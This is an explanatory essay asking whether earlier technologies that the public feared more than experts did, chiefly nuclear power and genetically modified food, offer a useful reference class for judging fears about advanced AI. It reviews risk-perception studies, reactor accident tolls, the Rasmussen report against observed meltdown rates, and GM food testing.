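# Technologies the public feared more than experts did, and whether advanced AI is one of them

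## What does it mean to say that experts judged a technology safer than the public did?

Some technologies have worried the public more than they worried the specialists who studied them. Nuclear power is the standard example, and genetically modified food, self-replicating nanomachines and mobile-phone radiation are usually listed with it. Some people use these cases to argue that the present fear of artificial intelligence should be given less weight, because experts stayed calm about earlier technologies that frightened the public, and the experts turned out to be right. The present fear is mostly about advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed people across most cognitive work, including systems that developers expect but have not yet built.

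The four cases have little in common technically. Nuclear reactors make electricity by splitting uranium atoms, and their opponents feared an accident that would spread radioactive material over a wide area. Genetically modified (GM) food comes from crops whose DNA scientists have altered in the laboratory, and many shoppers suspect it is harmful to eat. Self-replicating nanomachines are hypothetical molecule-sized robots that would build copies of themselves, and "grey goo" is the imagined disaster in which they consume the living world. Mobile phones and their masts emit radio waves, which some people believe cause cancer.

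For the argument to work, each case needs an expert-public gap, meaning that specialists and lay people answer the same question about a hazard and disagree about how dangerous it is. Most of the difficulty is in establishing that they are answering the same question. An engineer who says that a reactor kills almost nobody in a normal year does not contradict a neighbour who says that it could one day make the county uninhabitable.

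### Measuring how dangerous a technology seems

Much of the research on gaps between expert and public views of risk goes back to Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, three psychologists in Eugene, Oregon. Decades later, Fischhoff recalled in Scientific American's *When Assessing Novel Risks, Facts Are Not Enough* that leaders of the nuclear and GM industries had started telephoning the group to complain that people disliked their technology and to ask them to do something about it. The group decided to find out what people actually thought.

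Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein had people rate many hazards on many scales. For *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), they asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to rate 30 activities and technologies. Their next study, *Rating the Risks* (1979), compared lay people with experts. The lay groups were 40 League members, 30 college students and 25 members of the Active Club, a local club for business and professional people. The experts were 15 professional risk assessors from around the United States, in fields that ranged from law to biochemistry.

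Everyone first ranked the 30 items from least to most risky. They then gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a 12 meant "20 percent more risky" and a 200 meant twenty times as risky. They were urged to cross-check and adjust their numbers until they believed them.

The League members and the students ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30. The Active Club put it eighth, and the experts put it twentieth in the ranking that Slovic reprinted in his *Science* review, *Perception of risk* (1987). People usually have this result in mind when they say that experts thought nuclear power safer than the public did.

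The difference is large, but less clear-cut than the summary suggests. "The public" here means three small groups, and the businesspeople's ratings were quite far from the students'. The experts were not reactor specialists, and they rated some hazards as riskier than the lay groups did: X-rays, surgery, swimming and non-nuclear electric power.

To explain the scores, the researchers also had each group rate every hazard on nine characteristics, such as whether people face the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. Many of these ratings were correlated. When people saw a risk as voluntary, for example, they typically also saw it as familiar and controllable. Factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding a few dimensions that underlie a set of correlations, showed that two dimensions could represent all nine scales.

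Risk researchers came to call these dimensions dread and unknown risk. Dread is how much people see a hazard as catastrophic, uncontrollable, fatal and imposed on them. Unknown risk is how much they see it as new, unobservable, delayed in its effects and poorly understood by science. Every hazard gets a score on both, so researchers can map hazards with dread on one axis and unknown risk on the other.

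In *Rating the Risks*, nuclear power scored at or near the bad extreme on every characteristic. X-rays also expose people to radiation, but lay people saw them as more voluntary, more familiar and less catastrophic than nuclear power.

People describing that study rarely mention that the experts' average ratings on the nine characteristics were much like everyone else's. So the experts also saw nuclear power as dreaded and potentially catastrophic, but that did not affect how "risky" they called it. Their risk scores were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics. The researchers could, however, predict the League members' and students' risk scores almost perfectly from their ratings of dread and lethality and the number of deaths they expected in normal and in disastrous years.

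### A typical year and a very bad year

The experts seemed to treat risk and annual deaths as the same thing. The researchers found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 hazards, and the experts' scores followed those estimates very closely. Lay people's scores followed them only loosely.

Lay people often had death tolls wrong, but that does not explain why they feared nuclear power more than experts did. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reported that people judged homicide to be about as common a cause of death as stroke, which killed about 11 times as many Americans. But people who strongly opposed nuclear power believed that it killed very few people in a typical year, and technical experts gave much the same answer, as Fischhoff recounts in Scientific American.

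The disagreement between experts and the public reappears in estimates for a very bad year. *Rating the Risks* asked people how many times more deaths a disastrous year would bring than an average one, then multiplied that number by their estimate for an average year. Almost 40 percent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if next year were disastrous, and more than 25 percent expected at least 100,000. The paper compared these numbers with the Reactor Safety Study, the US government's large technical assessment of reactor accidents, which estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and that the odds against it in any one year, with 100 reactors running, were about 2,000,000 to 1.

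That comparison needs some care because "prompt" deaths leave out cancers that appear years later, which the survey question did not exclude. The survey also asked how bad a disastrous year would be, not how likely one was. But the disagreement extended to likelihood. The opponents of nuclear power whose views Slovic and colleagues describe expected a serious accident within their lifetimes, with hundreds of thousands or even millions of deaths.

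Someone can accept that a technology kills few people in a typical year and still think it dangerous. Suppose a technology kills nobody for 999 years and 100,000 people in the thousandth. Its toll in a typical year is zero, but its long-run average is 100 deaths a year. Two people can agree on everything that has happened so far and still disagree enormously about that one year, and many years without deaths will do little to settle their disagreement.

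Counting past accidents could not settle the disagreement in 1980 either. The experts' figure for the worst accident came from a model that used estimated failure rates for reactor parts and judgments about how those failures might combine. Slovic and colleagues quote official reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study who were "certain" that its error bands were too narrow but could not say by how much. Slovic and colleagues concluded that the gap between experts and the public did not itself show which side was more accurate. Vivid images of disaster could inflate public fear, and experts could overlook ways for a system to fail.

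The fear of advanced AI that people want to discount is largely a fear of what it could do in a very bad year. An expert judgment that AI does little harm in a typical year would not address that fear, just as the low annual death toll from nuclear reactors did not reassure their opponents.

### Deaths, ratings and support

People use "the gap" for three different measurements, and one technology can give a different answer on each.

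A gap in estimated deaths is found by asking experts and the public how many people a technology will kill. For nuclear power, the two groups' estimates were very close for a typical year but far apart for a bad one. Of the three gaps, this is the only one where later events can simply show whether the estimates were right, though for rare disasters that may take a very long time.

When people rate how risky a technology is, their ratings depend on what they take "risky" to mean. *Rating the Risks* found that experts based their ratings on annual deaths, while lay people also considered dread and the potential for disaster. The League could therefore rank a technology first and the experts rank it twentieth even if both groups expected the same number of deaths next year. The expert ratings measure something narrower because they leave out dread, but that doesn't make them more correct.

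A gap in support is a difference in whether people think a technology should be built, bought or allowed, which depends on its benefits, costs and alternatives as well as its risks. The opponents in Slovic and colleagues' account thought nuclear power brought little benefit, because they believed other energy sources were adequate or could be made so by conservation. Someone with that belief would reject even a fairly safe reactor. Fischhoff writes in Scientific American that people who like the idea of capturing carbon dioxide may oppose doing it at coal plants, since cleaner coal could make mountaintop-removal mining more acceptable. They can oppose it even if they agree with the engineers about every fact of the technology.

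The argument about AI tends to blur the differences between forecasts, scores and votes. Saying that the experts proved right makes sense for a forecast of deaths, but much less sense for a score that expresses dread or a vote against a power station. Yet scores and votes make up a large part of the evidence that the public was more afraid.

### When scientists are the more worried side

Experts are not always calmer than the public, as a large American survey of the same two groups shows. Pew Research Center (2015) compared the general public with members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the country's large general scientific society. It surveyed 2,002 randomly chosen adults and 3,748 US-based scientists, according to Live Science's *From GMOs to Climate, Public Disagrees with Scientists*.

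| Statement | AAAS scientists who agreed | US adults who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| GM food is generally safe to eat | 88% | 37% |
| The country should build more nuclear power plants | 65% | 45% |
| Human activity is the main cause of climate change | 87% | 50% |

Pew Research Center's *Public and Scientists’ Views on Science and Society* reports that, of the 13 issues surveyed, GM food produced the widest gap between scientists and the public, at 51 percentage points. Most adults (57 percent) called GM food unsafe rather than being undecided. Scientists were also more favourable than the public towards nuclear power, by 20 points.

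On climate change, scientists were more alarmed than the public, the reverse of the pattern with GM food. *Poll finds gaping chasm in views between U.S. public, scientists* (Dunham, 2015), a news agency report, says that 87 percent of scientists but only 50 percent of the public thought climate change was mostly caused by human activity. A quarter of the public saw no solid evidence of warming at all. Anyone who expected the public to be more alarmed than scientists, because that was true of GM food, would have been wrong about climate change.

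But the three rows measure different things. The GM question is about danger, the nuclear question about support, and the climate question about causes. Someone could accept that people are warming the planet but expect the effects to be mild, so the climate row is only indirect evidence of how alarmed people are. The AAAS also includes scientists from every field, so the 88 percent figure can include an astronomer's opinion of GM maize, which may not qualify as expert opinion. Pew therefore compared the public with scientists in general rather than with specialists in each subject.

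### Reference classes and base rates

The argument from past technologies relies on an ordinary kind of reasoning. Suppose a commuter wonders whether tomorrow's 8:15 train will be late. She has taken it on the last 50 workdays and it was late on 5 of them, so she puts the chance at 10 percent. Those 50 mornings are her reference class, the group of past cases she uses to estimate the probability of a new one. The 10 percent is the base rate, the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred.

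Then she sees that snow is forecast. It snowed on 4 of the 50 mornings, and the train was late on 3 of those. Snowy mornings are also a reference class, with a base rate of 75 percent. She can't choose between the two classes by arithmetic. She has to decide which features of tomorrow matter for trains. The narrower class looks more relevant, but it includes only four mornings.

For AI, the proposed reference class is technologies that the public feared more than experts did, and the outcome is serious harm. A false alarm is a warning of serious harm that later evidence showed to be mistaken, which excludes warnings that led people to prevent the harm. If all four of the usual cases were false alarms, the base rate is zero out of four. That count alone does not determine how much anyone should change their estimate of the probability that AI will cause serious harm.

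A case belongs in this class only if the public was in fact more afraid than experts on the same question and the outcome can be measured. Nuclear power clearly meets the first condition, at least when the question is about a very bad year. Measuring its outcome requires counting the people reactor accidents have killed.

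## Was the public wrong about nuclear power?

The core of a power reactor, which holds its uranium fuel, has melted in three well-known accidents, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. A reactor can hardly release a large amount of radioactive material unless its core melts. Experts in the 1970s made two claims about reactor safety, that cores would almost never melt and that few people would die when one did. The second claim has held up much better than the first.

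### How many people the accidents killed

Chernobyl was the deadliest reactor accident. Two workers died in the immediate aftermath, according to *Sources and Effects of Ionizing Radiation* (2011), a review by UNSCEAR, the United Nations' committee of radiation scientists. Very high doses of radiation gave 134 plant staff and emergency workers acute radiation syndrome, which killed 28 of them. Another 19 of the 134 had died by 2006, mostly of causes that doctors don't usually associate with radiation.

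After the Chernobyl accident, children got thyroid cancer because radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland, contaminated fresh milk and the authorities were slow to act. By 2005, doctors had diagnosed more than 6,000 thyroid cancers in people who were children or teenagers at the time of the accident, and 15 of those patients had died. UNSCEAR attributes a substantial fraction of these cases to the accident. According to Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?*, the committee later looked at cases up to 2015 and attributed about 5,000 of some 20,000 to radiation.

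These figures add up to about 45 deaths with a fairly clear link to Chernobyl. The equivalent number for Fukushima is close to zero. UNSCEAR's chair, Gillian Hirth, said that nobody had documented harm to residents' health that could be directly attributed to radiation (UN Information Service, 2021). The committee also thought it unlikely that such harm would be discernible in future. Japan's government has accepted one worker's fatal lung cancer as related to radiation. *UNSCEAR 2020 Annual Report*, an article by Kataoka for a Japanese anti-nuclear group, calls the committee's finding a "unilateral assessment".

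The evacuation of Fukushima killed far more people than the radiation did. Japanese authorities attribute about 2,300 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture to the aftermath of the disaster, many of them old people who had to leave hospitals and care homes. The earthquake and tsunami also drove people from their homes, so some of those deaths would have happened without a reactor accident. UNSCEAR's report doesn't include any of them. Japan's Ministry of the Environment notes that the report covers only harm from radiation exposure, which leaves out distress and the loss of homes and livelihoods. So it can be true both that radiation killed almost nobody at Fukushima and that the accident contributed to many hundreds of deaths.

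Something similar happened after Chernobyl. UN experts called the effect on mental health the largest health problem caused by the explosion, according to RFE/RL.

### Cancers that nobody can identify

The larger death tolls that people quote for these accidents are mostly projections. No test can show whether radiation caused a particular person's cancer, and many people die of cancer anyway, so scientists estimate how much radiation a population received and multiply it by a risk factor. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl* gives a standard factor of a 5 percent chance of fatal cancer per sievert. A sievert is several hundred times the dose a person gets from natural sources in a year.

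Three Mile Island shows how the method works. The accident killed nobody at the time. According to official estimates, roughly two million people living nearby received an average extra dose of about 0.00001 sievert, less than from a chest X-ray. Multiplying that dose by two million people and then by 5 percent gives one death, in a population where several hundred thousand people would die of cancer anyway.

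The calculation uses the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that harm is proportional to dose even at very low doses, so a thousandth of the dose carries a thousandth of the risk. The main evidence for the risk factor comes from survivors of the atomic bombs dropped on Japan, many of whom received high doses all at once. UNSCEAR finds reasonable evidence that acute doses above 0.1 sievert increase cancer, but no conclusive evidence in adults for doses much smaller than that. Radiation might do no harm below some threshold, or small doses might be more harmful than the model predicts.

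The assumption hardly affects the estimate of deaths among Chernobyl's firefighters, but it greatly affects the total, because most of the exposed people received small doses. A Chernobyl Forum (2005) report, by UN agencies and the three worst-affected countries, projected up to several thousand extra cancer deaths among the most exposed groups, on top of perhaps 100,000 expected anyway. Nuclear Engineering International's *consequences for health* breaks down the figure of 4,000 deaths: 47 emergency workers, 9 children with thyroid cancer, and 3,940 projected deaths among some 586,000 workers, evacuees and residents. The World Health Organization's (WHO) 2006 figure, reported in UN News' *UN issues landmark health report on Chernobyl*, was up to 9,000 because it also counted people in less contaminated areas.

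UNSCEAR decided not to project the number of deaths among people who received low doses, because it considered the uncertainty unacceptable. It still accepts the linear model as a cautious rule for protecting people. It says that any increase at those doses would be too small to detect, not that there was none. Four thousand extra deaths among 100,000 would be hard to find in national statistics, so the failure to find them is weak evidence that they didn't occur.

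WHO's 2013 assessment of Fukushima estimated that thyroid cancer would increase most, in relative terms, among girls exposed as infants in the most contaminated places. Their lifetime risk would rise from about 0.75 percent to about 1.25 percent. The estimate relied on the same kind of model and on deliberately cautious guesses about dose.

### Deaths for each unit of electricity

Coal and gas kill people every year, mostly through air pollution, but these deaths rarely make the news. Our World in Data, a research website based in Oxford, estimates the deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity. Its figures are 24.6 for coal, 2.8 for gas, 0.04 for wind, 0.03 for nuclear and 0.02 for solar.

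The death rate for nuclear power depends on which Chernobyl deaths it includes, but the choice makes little difference to the comparison with fossil fuels. Nuclear power stations have generated roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours. If Chernobyl eventually kills all 9,000 people in WHO's projection, and the Fukushima reactors caused all 2,300 of the later deaths there, the rate is 0.11 deaths per terawatt-hour. That is about a twenty-fifth of the rate for gas and less than a two-hundredth of the rate for coal. The popular claim that nuclear, wind and solar are equally safe is less secure, because on these assumptions nuclear is several times deadlier than the other two.

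That average leaves out any disaster that has not happened yet. To have killed as many people per terawatt-hour as gas, nuclear power would have to have caused about 280,000 deaths in total. Some opponents in the 1970s expected an accident that large. None has come close, but whether one could happen depends on how often reactors fail and how badly.

### How Rasmussen's team estimated the odds

American officials estimated how bad a nuclear accident could be well before they had a serious estimate of how likely one was. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a 1957 government study which estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the odds at around one in a million per reactor per year. It admitted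 that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

In 1972 the commission started a more ambitious study under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The result was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as the Rasmussen report or WASH-1400. Reactors of the kind it covered had run commercially for only about 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year), and none had melted down, so Rasmussen's team had to estimate the risk from the failure rates of parts.

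The team used two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches each time a safety system either works or fails. Some branches end in a melted core. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one safety system to the combinations of broken pumps, stuck valves and human mistakes that could cause it. The fault trees supply the probabilities for the event tree's branches, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that accident.

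Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. A cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. Either of two emergency pumps can then save the core, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the pumps fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 attempts, and the core melts once in 10 million reactor-years. But suppose the pumps share a basement, and in one pipe break in 1,000 the basement also floods and disables both. The core now melts about once in 900,000 reactor-years, so a meltdown is 11 times as likely. Engineers call the flood a common-cause failure. An analyst who has a good failure rate for the pumps but hasn't thought of the flood will get a precise estimate of the risk that is far too low.

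Rasmussen's team added up the probabilities of the accident sequences that could melt a reactor's core and got one melt in about 20,000 reactor-years. For the 100 reactors the United States expected to have by 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a melt each year. The team expected a typical melt to kill fewer than one person, because the containment building would hold back most of the radioactive material.

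The study's executive summary said that events such as fires, dam failures and air crashes were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. This comparison covered only deaths soon after an accident. According to *All About Meltdowns*, by the campaign group Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, the study's worst case also included 45,000 fatal cancers over 50 years. So the people in *Rating the Risks* who expected more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year may not have been expecting more than the engineers thought possible, although the engineers thought such a toll was extraordinarily unlikely.

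The commission's successor as regulator soon lost confidence in the study. It appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which published its findings in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). The reviewers praised the fault-tree method as the best available tool, but they could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. They found its error bounds too narrow, partly because data were scarce and partly because common-cause failures were hard to quantify. They also found that Rasmussen's staff had evaded some valid criticism. On 18 January 1979 the regulator's chairman, Hendrie, sent Congress a statement accepting the group's findings (Hendrie, 1979).

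Ten weeks before part of the core at Three Mile Island melted, the regulator withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and stopped treating the study's overall risk estimate as reliable.

*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, from the electricity industry's research institute, defended the study. It argued that the study's results were more likely too pessimistic than too optimistic, and that if they were too optimistic, it was by less than a factor of 4.

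### Predicted and observed meltdowns

Reactors have now run long enough for a rough check on how often their cores melt. Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, counted four core-melt accidents at power reactors up to the end of 2011: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima, and a 1967 accident near Dumfries in Scotland. They counted the three melted cores at Fukushima as one accident because a single earthquake and tsunami caused them all. Reactors had run for 14,766 reactor-years by then, which gives one accident in about 3,700 reactor-years.

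At Rasmussen's rate of one accident in 20,000 reactor-years, those 14,766 reactor-years should have produced 0.74 accidents, and the chance of four or more would have been under 1 percent. Because four events is a small number, Rose and Sweeting also calculated a 95 percent confidence interval. It runs from one accident in 1,442 reactor-years to one in 13,548, which excludes Rasmussen's figure.

The answer changes somewhat with the method of counting:

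| What is counted | Core melts | Reactor-years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen's prediction | – | – | 1 in 20,000 |
| Accidents worldwide to 2011 | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Melted reactors worldwide to 2011 | 6 | 14,766 | 1 in 2,500 |
| US power reactors to 2011 | 1 | 3,731 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Accidents worldwide to early 2025 | 4 | about 21,000 | 1 in 5,200 |

The last row assumes that about 443 reactors, the number Rose and Sweeting used for their forecasts, ran throughout the 14 years after Fukushima. No power reactor melted down in that time. At Rose and Sweeting's rate, the chance of no accident in those years was about 19 percent, so the lack of one is only weak evidence that their rate is too high.

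The worldwide count alone is an unfair test of Rasmussen's estimate, because his team studied American reactors cooled by ordinary water. Chernobyl was a Soviet design with known flaws, and its operators were running it improperly during a test. The Scottish reactor was cooled by gas. The American record is a fairer test, but it contains just one melt. If Rasmussen was right, the chance of at least one melt in 3,731 reactor-years was about 17 percent, so the American record suggests that his estimate was too low but doesn't prove it.

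Not all later experts repeated his figure either. Rose and Sweeting cite American and German studies from the following 15 years, whose estimates ranged from one core melt in 250,000 reactor-years to one in about 2,900. The highest estimate was close to the observed rate.

*Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) argued that the risk of another major accident was much greater than the industry believed. The underlying study, Wheatley and colleagues' *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, covered a much wider set of failures, 216 events in all, and estimated that the world's reactors were having 1 to 1.4 such events a year by 2014. That rate cannot be compared with Rasmussen's one in 20,000, because the list includes incidents as well as accidents, and most readers would not call many of them disasters. Sovacool said in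 a University of Sussex statement that the standard method for predicting accidents was "problematic", particularly for the consequences of extreme ones.

The industry usually responds to this kind of counting by arguing that old accidents are weak evidence about present reactors. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* argues that lessons from each accident improve both new designs and existing plants. In 1975, Rasmussen's team similarly warned against applying its figure to reactors not yet built.

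Rose and Sweeting (2016), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, tried to test whether nuclear operators learn. Core melts were too rare to test this, so they looked at smaller accidents, using two lists. In a list from *The Guardian*, with 16 accidents at power plants, the accident rate leveled off at about one per 1,000 reactor-years. In Sovacool's longer list, it fell from about 10 per 1,000 reactor-years in 1963 to 4 in 2010. Rose and Sweeting concluded that there had been little or no learning, depending on the data. Neither list is complete, because the International Atomic Energy Agency makes countries' accident reports public for only 12 months. Operators have probably improved, but nobody has shown that they improved enough to make the older accidents irrelevant.

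The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group often critical of the industry, argues that risk assessments wrongly assume that plants always follow safety rules and have no design problems. According to the group, inspectors report more than a thousand violations and hundreds of design problems a year. Accidents would then be more frequent than the assessments predict, as they seem to have been.

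### The engineers who disagreed

Some specialists thought the official estimates were wrong before any of the three accidents. In February 1976 Gregory Minor, Richard Hubbard and Dale Bridenbaugh resigned from management jobs in General Electric's nuclear division in California. Time's *The San Jose Three* reported that they planned to campaign full time for a state referendum to restrict new reactors. A fourth engineer had just left the Nuclear Regulatory Commission over the dangers of nuclear power. Nader wrote in *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale* that all four were due to testify to Congress that month.

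Minor (1976) wrote in his resignation letter, "We cannot prevent major accidents or acts of sabotage." He was right about accidents. He also wrote that reactors and nuclear weapons endangered "the future of all life on this planet", but nothing that has happened since supports this claim about reactors. Someone can be right that experts have underestimated a risk and still misjudge how large it is.

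Four resignations can't show how common such doubts were, but some critics also stayed inside the system. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* (1974) contains lengthy comments from the agency's own regulatory staff on Rasmussen's draft, including suggestions for better justifying its methods and numbers. The Lewis group, whose criticisms the regulator accepted, also consisted of specialists. So some experts shared the doubts of people who distrusted the official figure for the probability of accidents.

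Even so, Kasperson, Hohenemser and colleagues wrote in *Institutional Responses to Different Perceptions of Risk* that the gap between experts and the public on nuclear power was unusually wide compared with other technologies.

### What people think now

Americans have become much more supportive of nuclear power. In Gallup's poll of spring 2025, 61 percent favoured using it for electricity, one point below the record. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 59 percent wanted more nuclear plants, up from 43 percent in 2020 and not far below the 65 percent of AAAS scientists who supported building more in Pew's earlier survey. If scientists' views have stayed roughly the same, most of the 20-point gap between them and the public has closed. But the survey of scientists is more than a decade old and covered scientists in general, so it is poor evidence of what nuclear specialists think in 2026.

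People may support reactors without being convinced that they are safe. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Understanding the Societal Challenges Facing Nuclear Power* (2022), the psychologist Nick Pidgeon described a "reluctant acceptance" of nuclear power in Britain. Support rose as politicians and companies presented it as a way to fight climate change and secure energy supplies, but in interviews people still doubted that experts truly understood the risks.

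Not all specialists trust their profession's judgment either. R. Scott Kemp, who teaches nuclear engineering at MIT, told students in autumn 2025 that the nuclear community largely ignored many of the problems his course had covered. He said its expert judgment was "not free of emotional bias" and that the community had a professional interest in promoting the technology.

### Which expert claims held

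The experts were right that reactors would kill few people in a typical year, and far fewer than coal or gas would for the same electricity. They also estimated the deaths from a bad accident more accurately than their opponents did. Chernobyl's official toll is thousands of deaths, even including every projected cancer, while many opponents expected hundreds of thousands or millions. Three Mile Island caused no deaths at the time and at most a handful of cancers later, which is close to what Rasmussen's team expected from a typical core melt.

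Reactor cores have melted about four or five times as often as the official estimate predicted, and the opponents who expected a serious accident in their lifetimes were right. Rasmussen's team allowed for an error of about a factor of five in its probabilities for fatal accidents, so the estimate was not far outside the team's own margin. Officials made a more serious mistake by presenting the result too confidently, as the regulator had conceded by 1979.

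The experts' focus on radiation deaths also led them to understate how disruptive an accident could be. Rasmussen's team thought the largest accident might require evacuating 290 square miles. Japan's evacuation orders after Fukushima covered more than 400, though three reactors had melted down and the evacuation rules may have been stricter.

Rasmussen's team put the chance of an accident that promptly killed 1,000 people at one in 100 million per reactor per year, but this estimate for the very worst accidents remains untested. About 21,000 reactor-years have passed without such an accident. That is long enough to rule out a rate of one every few thousand reactor-years, but not to distinguish one in 100 million from one in 100,000. The difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to build hundreds more reactors.

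## Was the public wrong about genetically modified food?

The fear of GM food is harder to test than the fear of reactors. A reactor accident happens in one place on one day, and doctors can count the first victims. If a food did slight harm to everyone who ate it, the damage would be spread across whole countries over many years, and nobody could identify a particular victim.

Plant breeders have always changed the genes of crops by crossing plants and keeping the best offspring. In genetic modification, scientists insert a chosen gene directly, sometimes from a species that could never breed with the crop. According to the National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), only two kinds of engineered trait were in widespread commercial use. Some engineered crops survive a herbicide, usually glyphosate (sold as Roundup), so a farmer can spray a whole field and kill only the weeds.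 Others make Bt toxins, insect-killing proteins whose genes come from bacteria.

Some people worried that the food would be toxic or cause allergies. Others worried that the new genes would spread to wild plants, that farmers would use more herbicide, or that a few companies would control the world's seed through patents. Pew asked scientists and the public only whether GM food is safe to eat, so we can't draw conclusions about the other three fears from the 51-point gap it found.

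### How scientists looked for harm in the food

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, had a committee read almost 900 publications and hear from 80 speakers, including prominent critics of GM food. Three philanthropic funds, the US Department of Agriculture and the National Academy of Sciences paid for the work.

GM food could be harmful if the new protein were toxic. Developers know what that protein is, so they can test it by feeding animals very large doses. In tests of a Bt toxin called Cry1F, the largest dose was equivalent to a 200-pound person eating about a quarter of a cup of the pure protein, and the animals showed no signs of poisoning.

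Genetic modification could also change a plant unintentionally, for instance by raising the level of a natural toxin. Ordinary breeding can do this too. In the 1980s Sweden banned a conventionally bred potato because its level of natural toxins was too high. An earlier National Academies report, from 2004, found that unintended effects were no more likely with genetic modification than with some conventional methods.

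To look for unintended changes, developers compare the chemistry of the GM plant with that of a near-identical plant without the new gene. Dow measured 62 components of a herbicide-resistant soybean and reported statistically significant differences in 16 and none in 29. Chance alone would produce two or three differences among 45 comparisons, so most of the 16 were probably real. But the differences were small, and Dow judged them harmless because the levels were within the range found in other soybeans.

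Researchers also feed the whole food to animals, which should reveal changes that nobody thought to measure. These tests are weak, partly because a rat can be given hundreds of times the normal dose of a single chemical but can't eat hundreds of times the normal amount of maize. The groups are also small. From one maize study with about ten female rats per diet, the National Academies committee calculated that the test would reliably detect a rise in white blood cells only if it was about 35 percent or more. The committee found no justification for considering such sensitivity adequate.

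A project in the European Commission's research programme showed how hard it can be to interpret feeding tests of genetically modified food. Scientists engineered rice to make a kidney-bean protein known to be toxic, then fed rats a diet containing 60 percent of this rice for 90 days. They found no meaningful difference between these rats and rats that ate ordinary rice. When they added extra toxin to the food, the rats' stomachs, intestines and pancreases changed. The toxin may have been harmless inside the rice, or the test may have been too weak to detect the harm.

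The European Commission funded a decade of research, ending in 2010, and concluded that GM crops "are not per se more risky" than conventional ones. It also concluded that the best way to judge a GM food before sale was a well-designed 90-day feeding study, combined with chemical analysis and toxicity tests of the new protein. In 2013 it made the 90-day studies compulsory.

Farm animals provide a much larger sample than laboratory rats. In a 2014 review that the National Academies committee relied on, Van Eenennaam and Young compared records of American livestock from 1983 to 2011. Over those years, the animals' feed went from containing no GM crops to being mostly GM. Their health and growth improved steadily, probably because of better farming. Most livestock die young, so these records can't rule out harm that takes decades to appear.

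### North America and Europe as an accidental experiment

Americans and Canadians have eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, while people in Britain and western Europe have eaten very little. If GM food caused a lot of disease, that disease should have become more common in North America after 1996, when farmers there first planted GM soybeans and maize, without a matching rise in Europe.

The National Academies committee looked for that pattern in several diseases and did not find it. Rates of some cancers rose and others fell, but the trends did not obviously change after 1996 and were similar in Britain. Autism diagnoses began to climb in the early 1990s in both the United States and Britain. Food allergies increased at about the same rate in both countries, although the American figures came from reports about children and the British ones from hospital admissions. Coeliac disease, an immune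 reaction to gluten, was already rising before 1996, and nobody was selling GM wheat, rye or barley.

This comparison can rule out a large effect but not a small one. Diets, diagnosis and much else changed over the same years, and some cancers take decades to develop. A one percent rise in a common cancer would not show up in these data, much as the projected Chernobyl cancers do not show up in national statistics.

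The committee concluded that the GM foods then on sale posed no greater risk to health than their conventional counterparts. No single line of evidence would justify much confidence in that conclusion, but each has a different weakness. The rat studies were small, the livestock were slaughtered young, and the national statistics were crude. A serious harm would have had to go undetected in all three, as well as in the chemical comparisons. The conclusion applies only to the crops the committee examined, because a new crop with a different gene could have different effects.

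### StarLink maize and Séralini's rats

StarLink was a Bt maize made by Aventis CropScience. Its Bt protein, Cry9C, broke down unusually slowly in artificial stomach fluid, which is a warning sign because many proteins that cause allergies also resist digestion. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore refused to approve the maize for people to eat but let farmers sell it as cattle feed. The protein then turned up in human food, and StarLink came off the market altogether.

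The EPA had correctly identified a possible risk, but its approval of StarLink maize for animals alone relied on keeping it separate from the maize people ate. Developers of a GM soybean had already recognised this problem. They had given the soybean a protein from Brazil nuts, and blood from people with Brazil nut allergies reacted to it in tests. They abandoned the crop because they couldn't guarantee that it would stay out of human food. After StarLink, the EPA stopped approving Bt crops for animals alone.

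StarLink corn was an embarrassing regulatory failure, but the National Academies committee found no persuasive evidence that it or any other GM food had made people ill. The soybean with a Brazil nut gene would probably have harmed people with nut allergies if nobody had tested it. The good health record therefore comes from tested crops, and it doesn't show that genetic modification is safe whichever gene is added.

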